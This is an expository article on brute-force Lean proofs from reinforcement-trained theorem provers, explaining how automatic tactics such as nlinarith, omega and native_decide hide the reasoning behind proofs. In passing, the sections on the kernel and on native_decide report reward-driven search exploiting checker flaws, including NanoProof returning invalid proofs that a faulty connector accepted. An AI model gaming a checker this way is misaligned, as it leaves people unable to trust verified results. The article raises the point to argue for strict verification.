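# Brute-force tactic proofs from reinforcement-trained theorem provers

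## Proof assistants, tactics and provers trained by reward

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof written as code. Writing such proofs by hand is slow. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) write in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Language models now do much of this writing. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek-Prover, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning. They made many attempts, and training strengthened whatever had led to an accepted proof.

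Theorem provers trained by reinforcement learning produce proofs that pass the same mechanical check as any other proof, but people often cannot follow them. When Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced AlphaProof's first competition proofs on a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean, the mathematician Floris van Doorn, who knows Lean well, replied that some single steps were a complete mystery. The difficulty came from how the proofs were built.

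### One proof from first goal to last

Take four natural numbers with a = b, b = c and c = d. Then a = d. Here is that theorem in Lean with a three-line proof, adapted from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the system's online textbook:

```lean
theorem chain (a b c d : Nat)
    (hab : a = b) (hbc : b = c) (hcd : c = d) : a = d := by
  apply Eq.trans hab
  apply Eq.trans hbc
  assumption
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The labels `hab`, `hbc` and `hcd` name the three hypotheses, and the claim comes after the last colon. The word `by` opens the proof, and at that point Lean has one goal, a = d. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. Each of the next three lines is a tactic, a command that closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones.

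`Eq.trans` is Lean's name for the transitivity of equality, the rule that p = q and q = r imply p = r. The first tactic applies this rule with `hab`. Since `hab` gives a = b, proving b = d is enough to prove a = d, so b = d becomes the new goal. The second tactic does the same with `hbc` and leaves c = d. The third, `assumption`, searches the hypotheses for one that matches the goal and finds `hcd`, which closes the last goal and completes the proof.

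The intermediate goals b = d and c = d appear nowhere in the file. An editor displays them as the cursor moves down the proof, but anyone reading only the text has to work them out, which Lean's textbook gives as a reason tactic proofs can be hard to read. The last line doesn't mention `hcd` either. Even with `assumption`, which is about the smallest piece of automation there is, a reader must repeat the search to know which fact it used.

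While the tactics run, Lean assembles a proof term, the complete low-level proof. For this theorem it comes to

```lean
Eq.trans hab (Eq.trans hbc hcd)
```

and here `hcd` does appear. The kernel, a small part of Lean on which all trust rests, checks the term. It pays no attention to the tactics. Working from the inside out, it confirms that b = c and c = d combine into b = d, that a = b and b = d combine into a = d, and that a = d is what the theorem claims. With `hcd` in the place of `hab` the pieces would not fit and the kernel would reject the term.

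This arrangement lets people write very elaborate tactics without trusting them. According to Lean's reference manual, the worst a faulty tactic can do is produce a confusing error message. Lample and colleagues called the kernel after every tactic in their own system, because tactics do sometimes build incorrect proofs. Search under a reward needs a strict checker, because it finds whatever proofs the checker accepts, including invalid ones. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that its prover ran Lean through a connecting program that at first did not pass the results of tactics to the kernel. The search returned 12 invalid proofs of problems in the validation set, all of which the connecting program had accepted.

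Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. According to its manual, there is no technical reason to prefer one proof term to another, though a reader may have many reasons to prefer one.

Most proofs use facts that have already been proved. In Lean, these usually come from mathlib, a community library of formal mathematics. Kripner and Straka count more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs in it. Provers cite mathlib's lemmas in their own proofs and learn from the human proofs it contains.

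In Isabelle, an older proof assistant, users also build proofs with tactics and a kernel checks the result. Its most common form, Isabelle/HOL, is based on classical higher-order logic, whereas Lean is based on dependent type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. Isabelle is also known for its tool Sledgehammer. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sledgehammer selects facts that may be relevant to a goal, sends the problem to external automatic provers, and then tries to reconstruct a proof inside Isabelle. This reconstruction makes the result trustworthy because nobody has to rely on the external provers.

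### How a prover learns from the checker

A model with no training on Lean would almost never write a valid tactic, so training begins with imitation. Kripner and Straka first trained their model on mathematical text and code, then on about 258,000 single proof steps from mathlib. Training then continues in a reinforcement loop, in which the model attempts a theorem, Lean accepts or rejects the attempt, the accepted proofs become training material, and the improved model tries the theorems again. The loop needs many theorem statements but no human proofs of them. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), another model translated around a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements for AlphaProof, and each verified proof or disproof then reinforced the prover.

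In each round of training described in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the model generated 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, 8,192 in all. The main reward was 1 for a proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other. A training signal that consists of this alone is a correctness-only reward. The method then compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If Lean accepts 4 of the 32, the average is 1/8, so an accepted proof is 7/8 above it and a rejected one 1/8 below. Training makes the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely, roughly in proportion to those differences. If all 32 attempts fail or all 32 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why Ren and colleagues picked problems that were hard for the model but within its reach, and why NanoProof spends less time on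 theorems it has never proved or proves every time.

This reward does not depend on how an accepted proof reads. Not every prover uses such a simple signal (NanoProof's reward also depends on how deep the proof is), but in all of them, success means that the checker accepts the proof.

Provers differ more in how they produce an attempt. Some search step by step. Lample and colleagues give the example of proving that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `induction k` splits this into two goals, one for k = 0 and one for the step from k to k + 1, which the prover can work on separately. For each goal, the model proposes several tactics. Lean runs them at once, the invalid ones are discarded, and each valid one adds a branch to the search tree. Another part of the system, called the critic, estimates the chance that a goal can be proved. A tactic that leaves two goals is useful only if both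 can be proved, so Lample and colleagues' system multiplies the two estimates. If the goals are rated 0.9 and 0.5, the tactic scores 0.45, and another tactic that leaves a single goal rated 0.6 looks better. The search also gives some time to branches it has seldom tried, and it stops when some set of branches has no open goals. AlphaProof and NanoProof also search this way, though what the critic predicts differs.

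Other provers, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, write the whole proof as text before Lean checks it. Kripner and Straka point out that, without feedback from Lean along the way, the model must work out what goals each tactic would leave. However, this approach lets the model plan. In one of its two modes, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reasons in ordinary language before it writes any Lean, while a step-by-step prover picks each tactic for the current goal. Planned proofs would therefore be expected to tend to follow an outline more than proofs found by step-by-step search. The distinction between the methods has become less clear, since Seed-Prover, a 2025 ByteDance system that writes whole proofs, makes heavy use of Lean's feedback.

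Researchers have mostly measured progress on two collections of problems, both described in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026). miniF2F has 488 formal statements from high-school competitions, up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half of them reserved for testing. PutnamBench has 672 problems in Lean from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

miniF2F and PutnamBench are both close to exhausted as tests. Seed-Prover reached 99.6% on the miniF2F test problems. In July 2024 Tsoukalas (2024), one of the makers of PutnamBench, reported that the methods they had tried solved 1 of the 640 Lean problems it then contained. By September 2026 several provers had solved all 672, according to the leaderboard entries cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026). Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that one of these systems averaged about six hours and $74 per problem.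 There is now little doubt that machines can prove competition theorems in Lean, and the proofs themselves have become more interesting to study.

### What makes a proof brute-force

A brute-force tactic proof relies mainly on heavy automation, enumeration of cases, or steps that a search happened to find, rather than on stated ideas. These features often occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

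Heavy automation means that one command does work which a textbook would spread over several lines. An example is

```lean
nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

which proves 2ab ≤ a² + b² for real numbers. The tactic `nlinarith` looks for a way to combine known inequalities into the one it needs. The square brackets hold a hint, a fact handed to the tactic to help it succeed, in this case that (a − b)² is never negative. Anyone who expands the square sees the whole argument, so automation alone need not make a proof obscure. With five hints of higher degree the reader's position is much worse.

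Enumeration replaces one argument about all the possibilities with a separate check of each. Kripner and Straka give the line

```lean
cases n <;> cases m
```

as a way to begin proving that a product nm of natural numbers is zero exactly when n or m is zero. Every natural number is either zero or the successor of another. The first command splits on n, the symbol `<;>` applies the second command to every goal that results, and four goals come out. People split cases like this all the time, with no automation to speak of. Four cases are easy to survey, and four hundred would need a machine even if each were trivial.

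The last feature is search residue: steps or odd syntax that remain in a proof because the search happened on them, though the argument has no need of them. During training NanoProof found a proof, 30 tactics long, that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for every complex number x. The fifth tactic is

```lean
simp only [Real.cos_sq, Real.sin_sq, mul_comm, neg_mul]
```

and it cites formulas for the squares of cosine and sine, in a problem that contains neither. Most of the other tactics move terms from one side to the other, swap factors or insert double negations. Kripner and Straka have a program that deletes tactics one at a time and keeps each deletion that leaves the proof valid. It cut this proof from 30 tactics to 3, and in a representative training run it managed to shorten 59% of all proofs longer than one tactic. Residue is therefore common, at least in this prover, and often a machine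 can clear it away.

The three remaining tactics bring everything to one side of the equation, expand, and simplify. A person working by hand would write (x + 7i)(x − 7i) = x² − 49i² and then use i² = −1, without which the identity would not hold. The short proof is correct, and someone who knows the commands can read it in a few seconds, but neither it nor the longer version states that i² = −1. The automatic tactics apply that fact without showing it.

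Correctness, readability and explanation are thus separate properties even in a three-line proof, and recent machine proofs are far longer. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists a proof of a single competition problem with 1,333 lines and 1,701 tactics. To follow it as one follows the proof of a = d, a reader would have to work out the goals after each tactic. Nobody needs to do that to be sure that the formal statement holds, because the kernel has already checked the proof. Jiang and colleagues stress that the kernel does not check whether that statement captures the intended problem, but a person can judge this by reading the statement alone. The remaining question is what a reader can learn from the proof beyond the fact that the theorem is true.

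## What the automatic tactics do and what they leave unsaid

An automatic tactic usually finds more than the proof file records. Sometimes the missing part is a short list of numbers that a reader could use to check the result by hand. In other cases it is a long computation or search with no short substitute. How much a reader loses depends on which tactic closed the goal and on the hints supplied in the proof.

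### Adding up inequalities: linarith

Linear inequalities are those without products or powers of variables, such as 2x < 3y. The tactic `linarith` proves them. Here is an example modelled on one in Mathlib's documentation:

```lean
example (x y z : ℚ) (h1 : x < 2*y) (h2 : 3*y < z)
    (h3 : 2*z < 3*x) : False := by
  linarith
```

`False` as the claim means that the three hypotheses cannot all hold. To prove this, `linarith` moves everything to the left, which gives x − 2y < 0, 3y − z < 0 and 2z − 3x < 0. It then searches for whole-number multipliers, none of them negative, that make the left sides add up to zero. Here 3, 2 and 1 work:

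3(x − 2y) + 2(3y − z) + 1(2z − 3x) = 0

All three terms are negative, so their sum would have to be below zero and equal to zero at once.

The multipliers 3, 2 and 1 form a certificate, which is data from an automatic procedure that is sufficient to check its result. Finding them is the hard part, and by default `linarith` does this with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. Users don't have to trust the search, because wrong multipliers would fail in the next step, where `linarith` confirms by ordinary algebra that the sum is zero and turns the argument into a proof term for the kernel.

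When the goal is itself an inequality, `linarith` assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. The documentation of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly known as Coq, illustrates the same method by deriving x + y < 3 from x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 4. If x + y were at least 3, then 4 − x − 2y, 4 − 2x − y and x + y − 3 would all be zero or more. But

(4 − x − 2y) + (4 − 2x − y) + 3(x + y − 3) = −1

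A textbook proof would add the two hypotheses and divide by 3 to get x + y ≤ 8/3. The `linarith` proof is the same argument, fully specified by the multipliers 1, 1 and 3. Over the rational numbers, such multipliers exist whenever linear hypotheses contradict each other, so in principle `linarith` can prove any linear fact that follows from linear hypotheses.

The file contains only the word `linarith`, so a reader has to work out which hypotheses matter and what to multiply each one by. A variant, `linarith?`, prints a reduced list of hypotheses that suffice, but the multipliers stay in the proof term, where few people look.

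### Multiplying first: nlinarith

The tactic `nlinarith` extends the method to inequalities with products. Before running `linarith`, it adds a hypothesis that each square in the existing hypotheses or the goal is nonnegative. It then multiplies pairs of the available inequalities, including the hints and the negated goal, and adds the results to the hypotheses. For example, it gets pq ≥ 0 from p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0. `linarith` then treats each product of variables, such as a²b, as a new variable.

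The theory behind this is a theorem of real algebra, the Positivstellensatz (German for "positivity theorem"). Start with the polynomials that the hypotheses make nonnegative, throw in every square, and keep adding and multiplying. Rocq's documentation calls the resulting collection a cone. Wherever the hypotheses hold, everything in the cone is zero or more. If −1 turns up in the cone, the hypotheses therefore cannot all hold. Take −x² ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0. No real number satisfies both, and the certificate is

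2(x − 1) + (x − 1)² − x² = −1

Over the real numbers, a certificate of this general kind exists whenever polynomial inequalities have no common solution. It can be hard to find because it may need products of many factors and squares of expressions that appear nowhere in the problem. `nlinarith`, which follows Rocq's tactic `nra`, searches only a small part of the cone. It multiplies inequalities in pairs, once, and the only squares it adds on its own are those that already appear in the problem. A hint extends the search by supplying a new square, which the tactic can then multiply by the other inequalities. Isabelle's library also has an arithmetic prover based on these certificates. In *positivstellensatz.ML*, Chaieb describes it as covering the linear method as a special case.

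The hint can look like the main idea of a proof without being it. Tang (2024), in *How does nlinarith work?*, asked other Lean users about a proof that ab + (a − b) ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 1. The whole proof was

```lean
nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

A person would look for a different square. Because a² + b² = 1, twice the difference between the two sides is

2(1 − ab − (a − b)) = (a − b − 1)²

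and that settles it. The hint, however, is (a − b)², without the 1. No sum of multiples of the hint, the hypothesis and the negated goal gives a contradiction, so the tactic has to multiply. Write N for ab + (a − b) − 1, which the negated goal makes positive. One combination that works is

N + N² + N(a − b)² + a²b² = (a² + b² − 1)(1 + N)

The right side is zero because a² + b² = 1. The left side is positive because N is positive and no other term is negative, which is a contradiction. `nlinarith` forms all the products used in this argument, though it may have found a different combination. Either way, a reader who assumes the hint is the key to the proof will be wrong, because the short argument depends on a square that doesn't appear in the file. The replies to Tang quoted the documentation's explanation of the method, but none gave a combination.

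### An Olympiad problem in one line

The best-known proof of this kind came from a language model that OpenAI trained on its own successful proofs. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, describe how it solved a problem from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad. Let a, b and c be the sides of a triangle. The task is to prove that

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

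The formal statement has two kinds of hypothesis: the sides are positive, and each is shorter than the other two together. The whole proof is

```lean
nlinarith [sq_nonneg (b - a), sq_nonneg (c - b), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The paper prints a version with four hints, two of which are the squares of a − c and c − a. These squares are equal, so one of them is redundant.

The hints are the squares of the three differences. To see how they prove the claim, multiply out one product of a hypothesis and a hint:

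(b + c − a)(b − c)² = b³ + c³ − b²c − bc² − ab² − ac² + 2abc

Now add the two similar products, (c + a − b)(c − a)² and (a + b − c)(a − b)². In the total, each cube appears twice, each of the six terms like b²c appears twice with a minus sign, and abc appears six times. Half of that total is

a³ + b³ + c³ + 3abc − (a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b)

which is also what remains when the left side of the claim is subtracted from the right. In short,

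3abc − a²(b + c − a) − b²(c + a − b) − c²(a + b − c)
= ½[(b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(a − b)²]

Each square has a weight in front of it. The weight b + c − a is positive because a is shorter than b and c together, and the other two are positive for the same reason. A sum of squares with positive weights cannot be negative, so the inequality holds.

This identity is the hidden certificate. Its `linarith` multipliers are 2 for the negated goal and 1 for each of the three products. To find it, the tactic has to pick those three products from a larger set. The positive sides, the triangle inequalities, the hints and the negated goal make ten inequalities, which give 55 pairs if each can also pair with itself, and the tactic adds more squares of its own.

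The one-line proof names the squares. It contains neither the weights nor the reason they are positive, and the triangle inequality, on which everything turns, appears only among the hypotheses. A longer proof can put the missing part in the file:

```lean
  have ha : 0 ≤ (b + c - a) * (b - c)^2 :=
    mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg _)
  have hb : 0 ≤ (c + a - b) * (c - a)^2 :=
    mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg _)
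  have hc : 0 ≤ (a + b - c) * (a - b)^2 :=
    mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg _)
  nlinarith [ha, hb, hc]
```

Each `have` states one weighted square, and the small `linarith` inside it proves that the weight is not negative. The last line only has to add the squares. The kernel accepts both proofs, but a reader of the second can reconstruct the identity in a minute. It is harder to say whether the identity also explains the inequality, which is part of the general question of what makes a proof explanatory.

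The certificate cannot settle whether the theorem needs a triangle. It does not, because the claim can be rearranged into a case of Schur's inequality, which holds for any three nonnegative numbers. *openai solves some formal math olympiad problems*, a summary post on the Alignment Forum, notes that OpenAI's announcement traced the hints to Schur's inequality. The proof by weighted squares still uses the triangle hypotheses, because one weight can be negative outside a triangle. Someone who met the theorem only in this form could easily think it was a fact about triangles.

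### How much of the work the model did

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) presented inventing terms like these as an ability that emerged from training and required a neural language model. In the discussion of *openai solves some formal math olympiad problems* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the Lean tactics seemed to do "most of the heavy lifting". On this view, the one-line proof is mainly evidence of the power of older search methods. Another commenter replied that something still had to produce the hints. With about ten symbols in a line and 10 to 100 choices for each, there are roughly 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ possible lines, of which perhaps a dozen would prove the theorem. This commenter admitted not knowing how well traditional solvers do on statements of this size.

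For the 1964 problem, the objection is the stronger argument. Three variables have only three pairwise differences, and squares of differences are the first thing people try on a symmetric inequality. A short program that passed all three squares to `nlinarith` would have found the proof without a neural network. The count of 10²⁰ lines treats every line as equally likely, which no sensible search would do.

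Another proof in Polu and colleagues' paper gives the reply more support. The problem comes from the 1990 AIME, an American competition. Given that

ax + by = 3, ax² + by² = 7, ax³ + by³ = 16 and ax⁴ + by⁴ = 42,

show that ax⁵ + by⁵ = 20. (The original problem asks for the value, and the formal statement supplies it.) The usual solution observes that each sum follows from the two before it: multiply the last one by x + y and subtract xy times the one before. This gives 16 = 7(x + y) − 3xy and 42 = 16(x + y) − 7xy, so x + y = −14 and xy = −38. The fifth sum is then 42 · (−14) + 16 · 38 = 20.

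After a little rearrangement, the model's proof calls `nlinarith` with four hints: the squares of x − y, a + b − 2, x + y − 2 and a − b − 2. Polu and colleagues report that only the first and third are necessary. (x + y − 2)² is not an obvious thing to try early. The file does not contain the numbers −14 and −38 or the rule that links each sum to the next, and it does not show which hints are necessary. The model did find something, but it is hard to tell what, and a reader learns less about the problem than from the 1964 proof.

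Polu and colleagues write that producing such hints seems to require "a non-trivial amount of mathematical intuition". *Ineq-Comp* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about crediting provers with that intuition. It changes inequalities in ways that are trivial for people, such as duplicating the variables or rewriting the algebra, and formal provers then do much worse. Someone who understood why the original inequality held would have little trouble with the new version. But part of the drop may be due to the tactics rather than the models. If duplicating the variables turns ten inequalities into twenty, `nlinarith` has to find its certificate among 210 pairs instead of 55.

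### Whole numbers: omega

If x is an integer, no even number 2y lies strictly between 2x and 2x + 2. `linarith` cannot prove this because the statement is false when fractions are allowed. For example, y = x + ½ puts 2y in the middle. The tactic `omega` is for such facts about integers and natural numbers.

```lean
example (x y : Int) (h1 : 2*x < 2*y) (h2 : 2*y < 2*x + 2) : False := by
  omega
```

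Since x and y are integers, h1 means 2y − 2x ≥ 1 and h2 means 2y − 2x ≤ 1. `omega` divides both by 2, which gives y − x ≥ ½ and y − x ≤ ½. It then rounds these to y − x ≥ 1 and y − x ≤ 0, which contradict each other.

The documentation for Lean's `omega` tactic describes the full procedure, which follows an algorithm by William Pugh. `omega` first negates the goal, as `linarith` does, and turns natural numbers into integers. It then removes division and remainders by introducing new variables. For example, it replaces n / 10, the whole part of n divided by 10, with α and records that 0 ≤ n − 10α ≤ 9, where n − 10α is the remainder. Next it uses the equations to eliminate variables, then works on the inequalities.

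`omega` removes a variable x from the inequalities by combining every lower bound on x with every upper bound. From f ≤ cx and c′x ≤ f′, with c and c′ positive, it gets c′f ≤ cf′, which no longer contains x. This is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method for real numbers that can miss contradictions over the integers. For example, every real number from 4/3 to 3/2 satisfies both 4 ≤ 3x and 2x ≤ 3, but no integer does. Elimination gives 8 ≤ 9, which is true, so it finds no contradiction. Rounding the bounds to x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1 reveals the contradiction here, but rounding may not help when the bounds contain other variables.

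Pugh's algorithm covers that gap with two further steps, the "dark" and "grey" shadows. If cf′ exceeds c′f by at least (c − 1)(c′ − 1), some integer x must lie between the bounds. If the difference is smaller, the algorithm tries each of a limited number of remaining possibilities. Lean's `omega` implements neither step. According to its documentation, this rarely matters in practice, partly because no gap arises when c or c′ is 1, and the tactic prefers to eliminate variables for which this is true. But Huỳnh (2025), in *More complete omega*, reported that `omega` could prove that a three-digit number is the sum of its digits times their powers of ten, but failed for five digits.

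A newer solver in Lean closes this gap. The Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic* describes it as complete for linear statements about integers. In *integer programming*, heitopai (2025) asked Lean users about a library for such problems. The Lean developer Kim Morrison recommended this solver over `omega` and said it would become the tactic `lia`.

Unlike `nlinarith`, `omega` usually appears without hints, so the reader has no clue to how the proof works. It can also hide case distinctions. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. For each subtraction a − b, `omega` records that either b ≤ a and the subtraction is the usual one, or a < b and the result is zero. It first looks for a contradiction without using these cases and splits into them only if that fails. A single `omega` call can therefore branch many times when there are several subtractions.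 Leaving out these steps is convenient when the arithmetic is routine, but it hides part of the argument when the arithmetic is the point of the problem.

### General search and library facts

Other tactics hide the use of known facts more than arithmetic. `simp` repeatedly rewrites a goal with lemmas that mathlib has marked for the purpose, until none applies. `simp only` with a list uses only the named lemmas, but `simp` alone doesn't show which of thousands it used. `aesop` searches a tree of possible steps, including `simp`. According to the Lean community's *Automation*, users can add rules with an estimated chance of success, such as 50%, and the search takes these estimates into account.

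The newest of the general tactics, `grind`, combines several methods. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to a shared whiteboard. Any fact one method derives goes on the board, where the others can use it, until two facts contradict each other. One method tracks which expressions are equal, another applies library theorems whose patterns match something on the board, and others split cases or do arithmetic. The documentation in Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics* warns against using `grind` on problems where the number of combinations explodes, such as large Sudoku-type puzzles.

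What `grind` will do with a given goal is hard to predict. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) trained four models to predict the correct case split from features of the goal, and none did better than chance. They could tell whether a split would make the search unmanageable only by running the tactic. People are unlikely to do better from the text alone, so the practical way to learn how `grind` closes a hard goal is to run it and inspect the result.

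Isabelle's Sledgehammer leaves a more informative trace. Called on a goal, it ranks the facts in the library by how relevant they look, partly by the symbols they share with the goal, and selects some hundreds. It translates these and the goal into the simpler logics of outside provers such as E, Vampire and cvc5. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer notes which facts the proof used, often just a handful, and gives them to one of Isabelle's own tactics, which searches again with those facts alone. The result can look like this:

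```isabelle
lemma "(a::nat) ≤ b ⟹ b ≤ c ⟹ c ≤ d ⟹ a ≤ d"
  by (metis le_trans)
```

Here `le_trans` is the rule that p ≤ q and q ≤ r imply p ≤ r, and `metis` is the tactic that rebuilds the proof in steps that the kernel can check. The script omits the outside prover's own proof and keeps only the name of the fact, so it doesn't show that the proof applies `le_trans` twice, with b and c as the intermediate terms. A reader who knows the library can often fill that in. In `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]`, by contrast, the named fact is trivial, and the whole argument is in how the tactic combines it with the other facts.

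Similar tools for Lean rebuild proofs in different ways. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) compares several that call the solver cvc5. One replays the solver's proof inside Lean. QuerySMT, which the paper introduces, uses the solver's output as hints for Lean's own tactics. A third setup accepts cvc5's result without rebuilding the proof. It serves as an upper limit for the other two, because rebuilding can fail even when the solver has found a proof. QuerySMT solved the most problems about integers and natural numbers, followed by `grind`, which calls no outside solver.

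This automation suits a trained prover. In the lecture slides *From Decision Procedures to...*, Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, calls tactics like `omega` and `grind` the calculator for proofs. If one command closes a goal that would otherwise take fifty steps, the model has far less to search, but the reader doesn't see those steps.

### Proof by computation: decide and interval_cases

Some statements need no search because a fixed procedure settles them. Every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 4, and it is enough to check this for the four possible remainders:

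```lean
example : ∀ r : Nat, r < 4 → r * r % 4 = 0 ∨ r * r % 4 = 1 := by
  decide
```

For a statement like this, Lean can build a small program that returns either a proof or a refutation. `decide` runs the program by unfolding definitions step by step. Here it computes 0, 1, 4 and 9, takes the remainders 0, 1, 0 and 1, and evaluates the statement as true. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, `decide` normally does this evaluation twice, once while running the tactic and once in the kernel, while `decide +kernel` does it only in the kernel.

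The proof is correct and anyone can repeat it, but the file does not give the general reason. Every whole number is either even, 2k, with the square 4k², or odd, 2k + 1, with the square 4(k² + k) + 1. A reader cannot tell from the output of `decide` whether the pattern has such a reason or is a coincidence among four numbers. The reason cannot be recovered from the proof either, because the proof consists only of the four checks. With `nlinarith`, a short certificate does exist, but the file does not show it.

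Case enumeration works the same way with a larger role for the author. Rocq's documentation states the principle for its own integer solver: if an integer p lies between c₁ and c₂, then p equals one of the integers in that range, and the prover can treat each separately. In Lean, `interval_cases` looks for a lower and an upper bound on a variable and replaces the goal with one goal per value. The following proof that 20 is not a square uses three automatic tactics together:

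```lean
example (n : ℕ) (h : n * n = 20) : False := by
  have h5 : n < 5 := by nlinarith
  interval_cases n <;> omega
```

The proof first needs the bound n < 5. If n were at least 5, then (n − 5)² + 10(n − 5) would be zero or more, but it equals n² − 25, which is −5 when n² = 20. Since natural numbers start at 0, `interval_cases` then produces five goals, for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and `omega` checks in each that n² is not 20.

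A person would say that 20 lies between 4² and 5². The file contains the 5 but not the 4, and it treats n = 4, the only close call, exactly like n = 0. The proof would look just as short for a range of five hundred, and nothing in its text would show that it required a hundred times as many checks.

Polu and colleagues noticed early that Lean's tactics trivialize many Olympiad problems that people find hard because of the calculation involved. Their model proved one such problem, which a person might not find straightforward, with the single command `refl`. This command succeeds when both sides of an equation compute to the same thing.

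### Trusting the compiler: native_decide

Evaluation in the kernel is slow and sometimes gets stuck. The tactic `native_decide` avoids both problems by compiling the decision procedure to machine code with Lean's compiler, running it, and accepting the answer. The kernel doesn't repeat the computation, so the proof depends on the compiler being correct.

Programmers can attach a faster implementation to a definition, and the compiled program then uses that implementation while the kernel would use the definition. If the two disagree, `native_decide` can prove a false statement. Carneiro (2025) writes in *ofReduceBool and all that* that a proof using `native_decide` relies on an unlimited set of extensions to the compiler as well as the compiler itself.

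The point became a public dispute in July 2025. The company Harmonic had tested its prover Aristotle on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and published the Lean proofs, some close to 100,000 characters long. In the discussion after Meiburg's (2025) announcement in *Harmonic*, a user pointed out that the proof of Problem 3 and both proofs of Problem 4 depended on Lean's axiom for compiled evaluation. Morrison reviewed the calls by hand and found them correct. Two of the computations, if run directly, produced an error and then fell back on a default value, which Morrison called scary even though the results were true.

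In the same discussion, Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, defended `native_decide` as a very powerful tactic that the company was not eager to give up. He said Harmonic rarely found errors in it, reported those it found, and updated Aristotle to avoid them. He added that the company could disable the tactic with little loss of performance for applications that required this, but did not think reinforcement learning for reasoning was one of them.

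A few hours later Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator who also writes Lean proofs of competition problems, argued that the need for a review like Morrison's meant the proofs were not formally verified. In Myers's view, if somebody has to read a proof to trust it, it has the status of an informal solution. Myers did not object to `native_decide` in a proof still being written, just as people leave gaps and fill them later, but thought it should not remain in the final version.

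Meiburg listed all sixteen calls, and each proved a small fact. The one in Problem 3 checked that the largest power of 2 dividing 8 has exponent 3. One in Problem 4 checked that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements, which plain `decide` could have done. Of the other fourteen, three involved sorting a set and eleven involved prime factors. The kernel could not evaluate these because the library defines the functions by a form of recursion that the kernel cannot unfold. A person could have proved all sixteen facts another way.

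So Achim's confidence that the theorems had correct proofs was sound, but Myers was right about the results' status. "Formally verified" is a useful label because it spares people the kind of review that Morrison carried out, and by Achim's account the company could easily have met the stricter standard. The case for strictness is also stronger for trained provers than for people, because a search under a reward will use any flaw it finds, as NanoProof's invalid proofs showed, while a person who uses `native_decide` to check that 8 = 2³ has no interest in exploiting a compiler flaw.

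Lean has since made the use of `native_decide` easier to inspect. A change that Breitner announced in February (*Heads up*, 2026) gives each compiled computation its own axiom, where one general axiom used to cover them all. When users list the axioms a theorem depends on, they now see each computed fact and can click on it to reach the tactic that introduced it. The Lean Language Reference also counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among those that may be malicious. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that can check a proof with several independently written kernels and rejects any axiom the user has not permitted. If the user permits only Lean's three standard axioms, comparator rejects any proof that relies on `native_decide`, even one that uses it only to compute the exponent of 2 in 8.

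## Reading AlphaProof's proofs line by line

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. For each goal it samples six tactics, and a tree search decides which of the resulting goals to pursue. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system generates variants of a problem it has not solved, sometimes millions, and continues training on them. The search works in Lean from the start, without an outline in words, so a finished proof is the unedited sequence of tactics that the search happened to find.

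### A two-step proof with four empty hints

Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) concerns four real numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. The claim is that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1

The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper prints six of AlphaProof's proofs, and the one for this problem has only two tactics. Here they are, with the names `ha`, `hb`, `hc`, `hc'` and `hd0` in place of the short proofs that a, b, c and d are not negative. The dots at the end stand for two more `pow_three` hints, one for c − d and one for 1 − a:

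```lean
have' := Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted
  ha hb hc hd0 ha hb
nlinarith [this hc' hd0 habcd,
  pow_three (a-b), pow_three (b-c), ...]
```

The long name in the first tactic belongs to mathlib's version, for four numbers, of the weighted inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means (weighted AM-GM). Take four weights that add up to 1 and four numbers, none of them negative. If you raise each number to the power of its weight and multiply the results, you get at most the weighted average of the numbers. AlphaProof uses a, b, c and d both as the numbers and as the weights, so the inequality becomes

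aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²

This gets rid of the awkward exponents and is the main idea of the proof.

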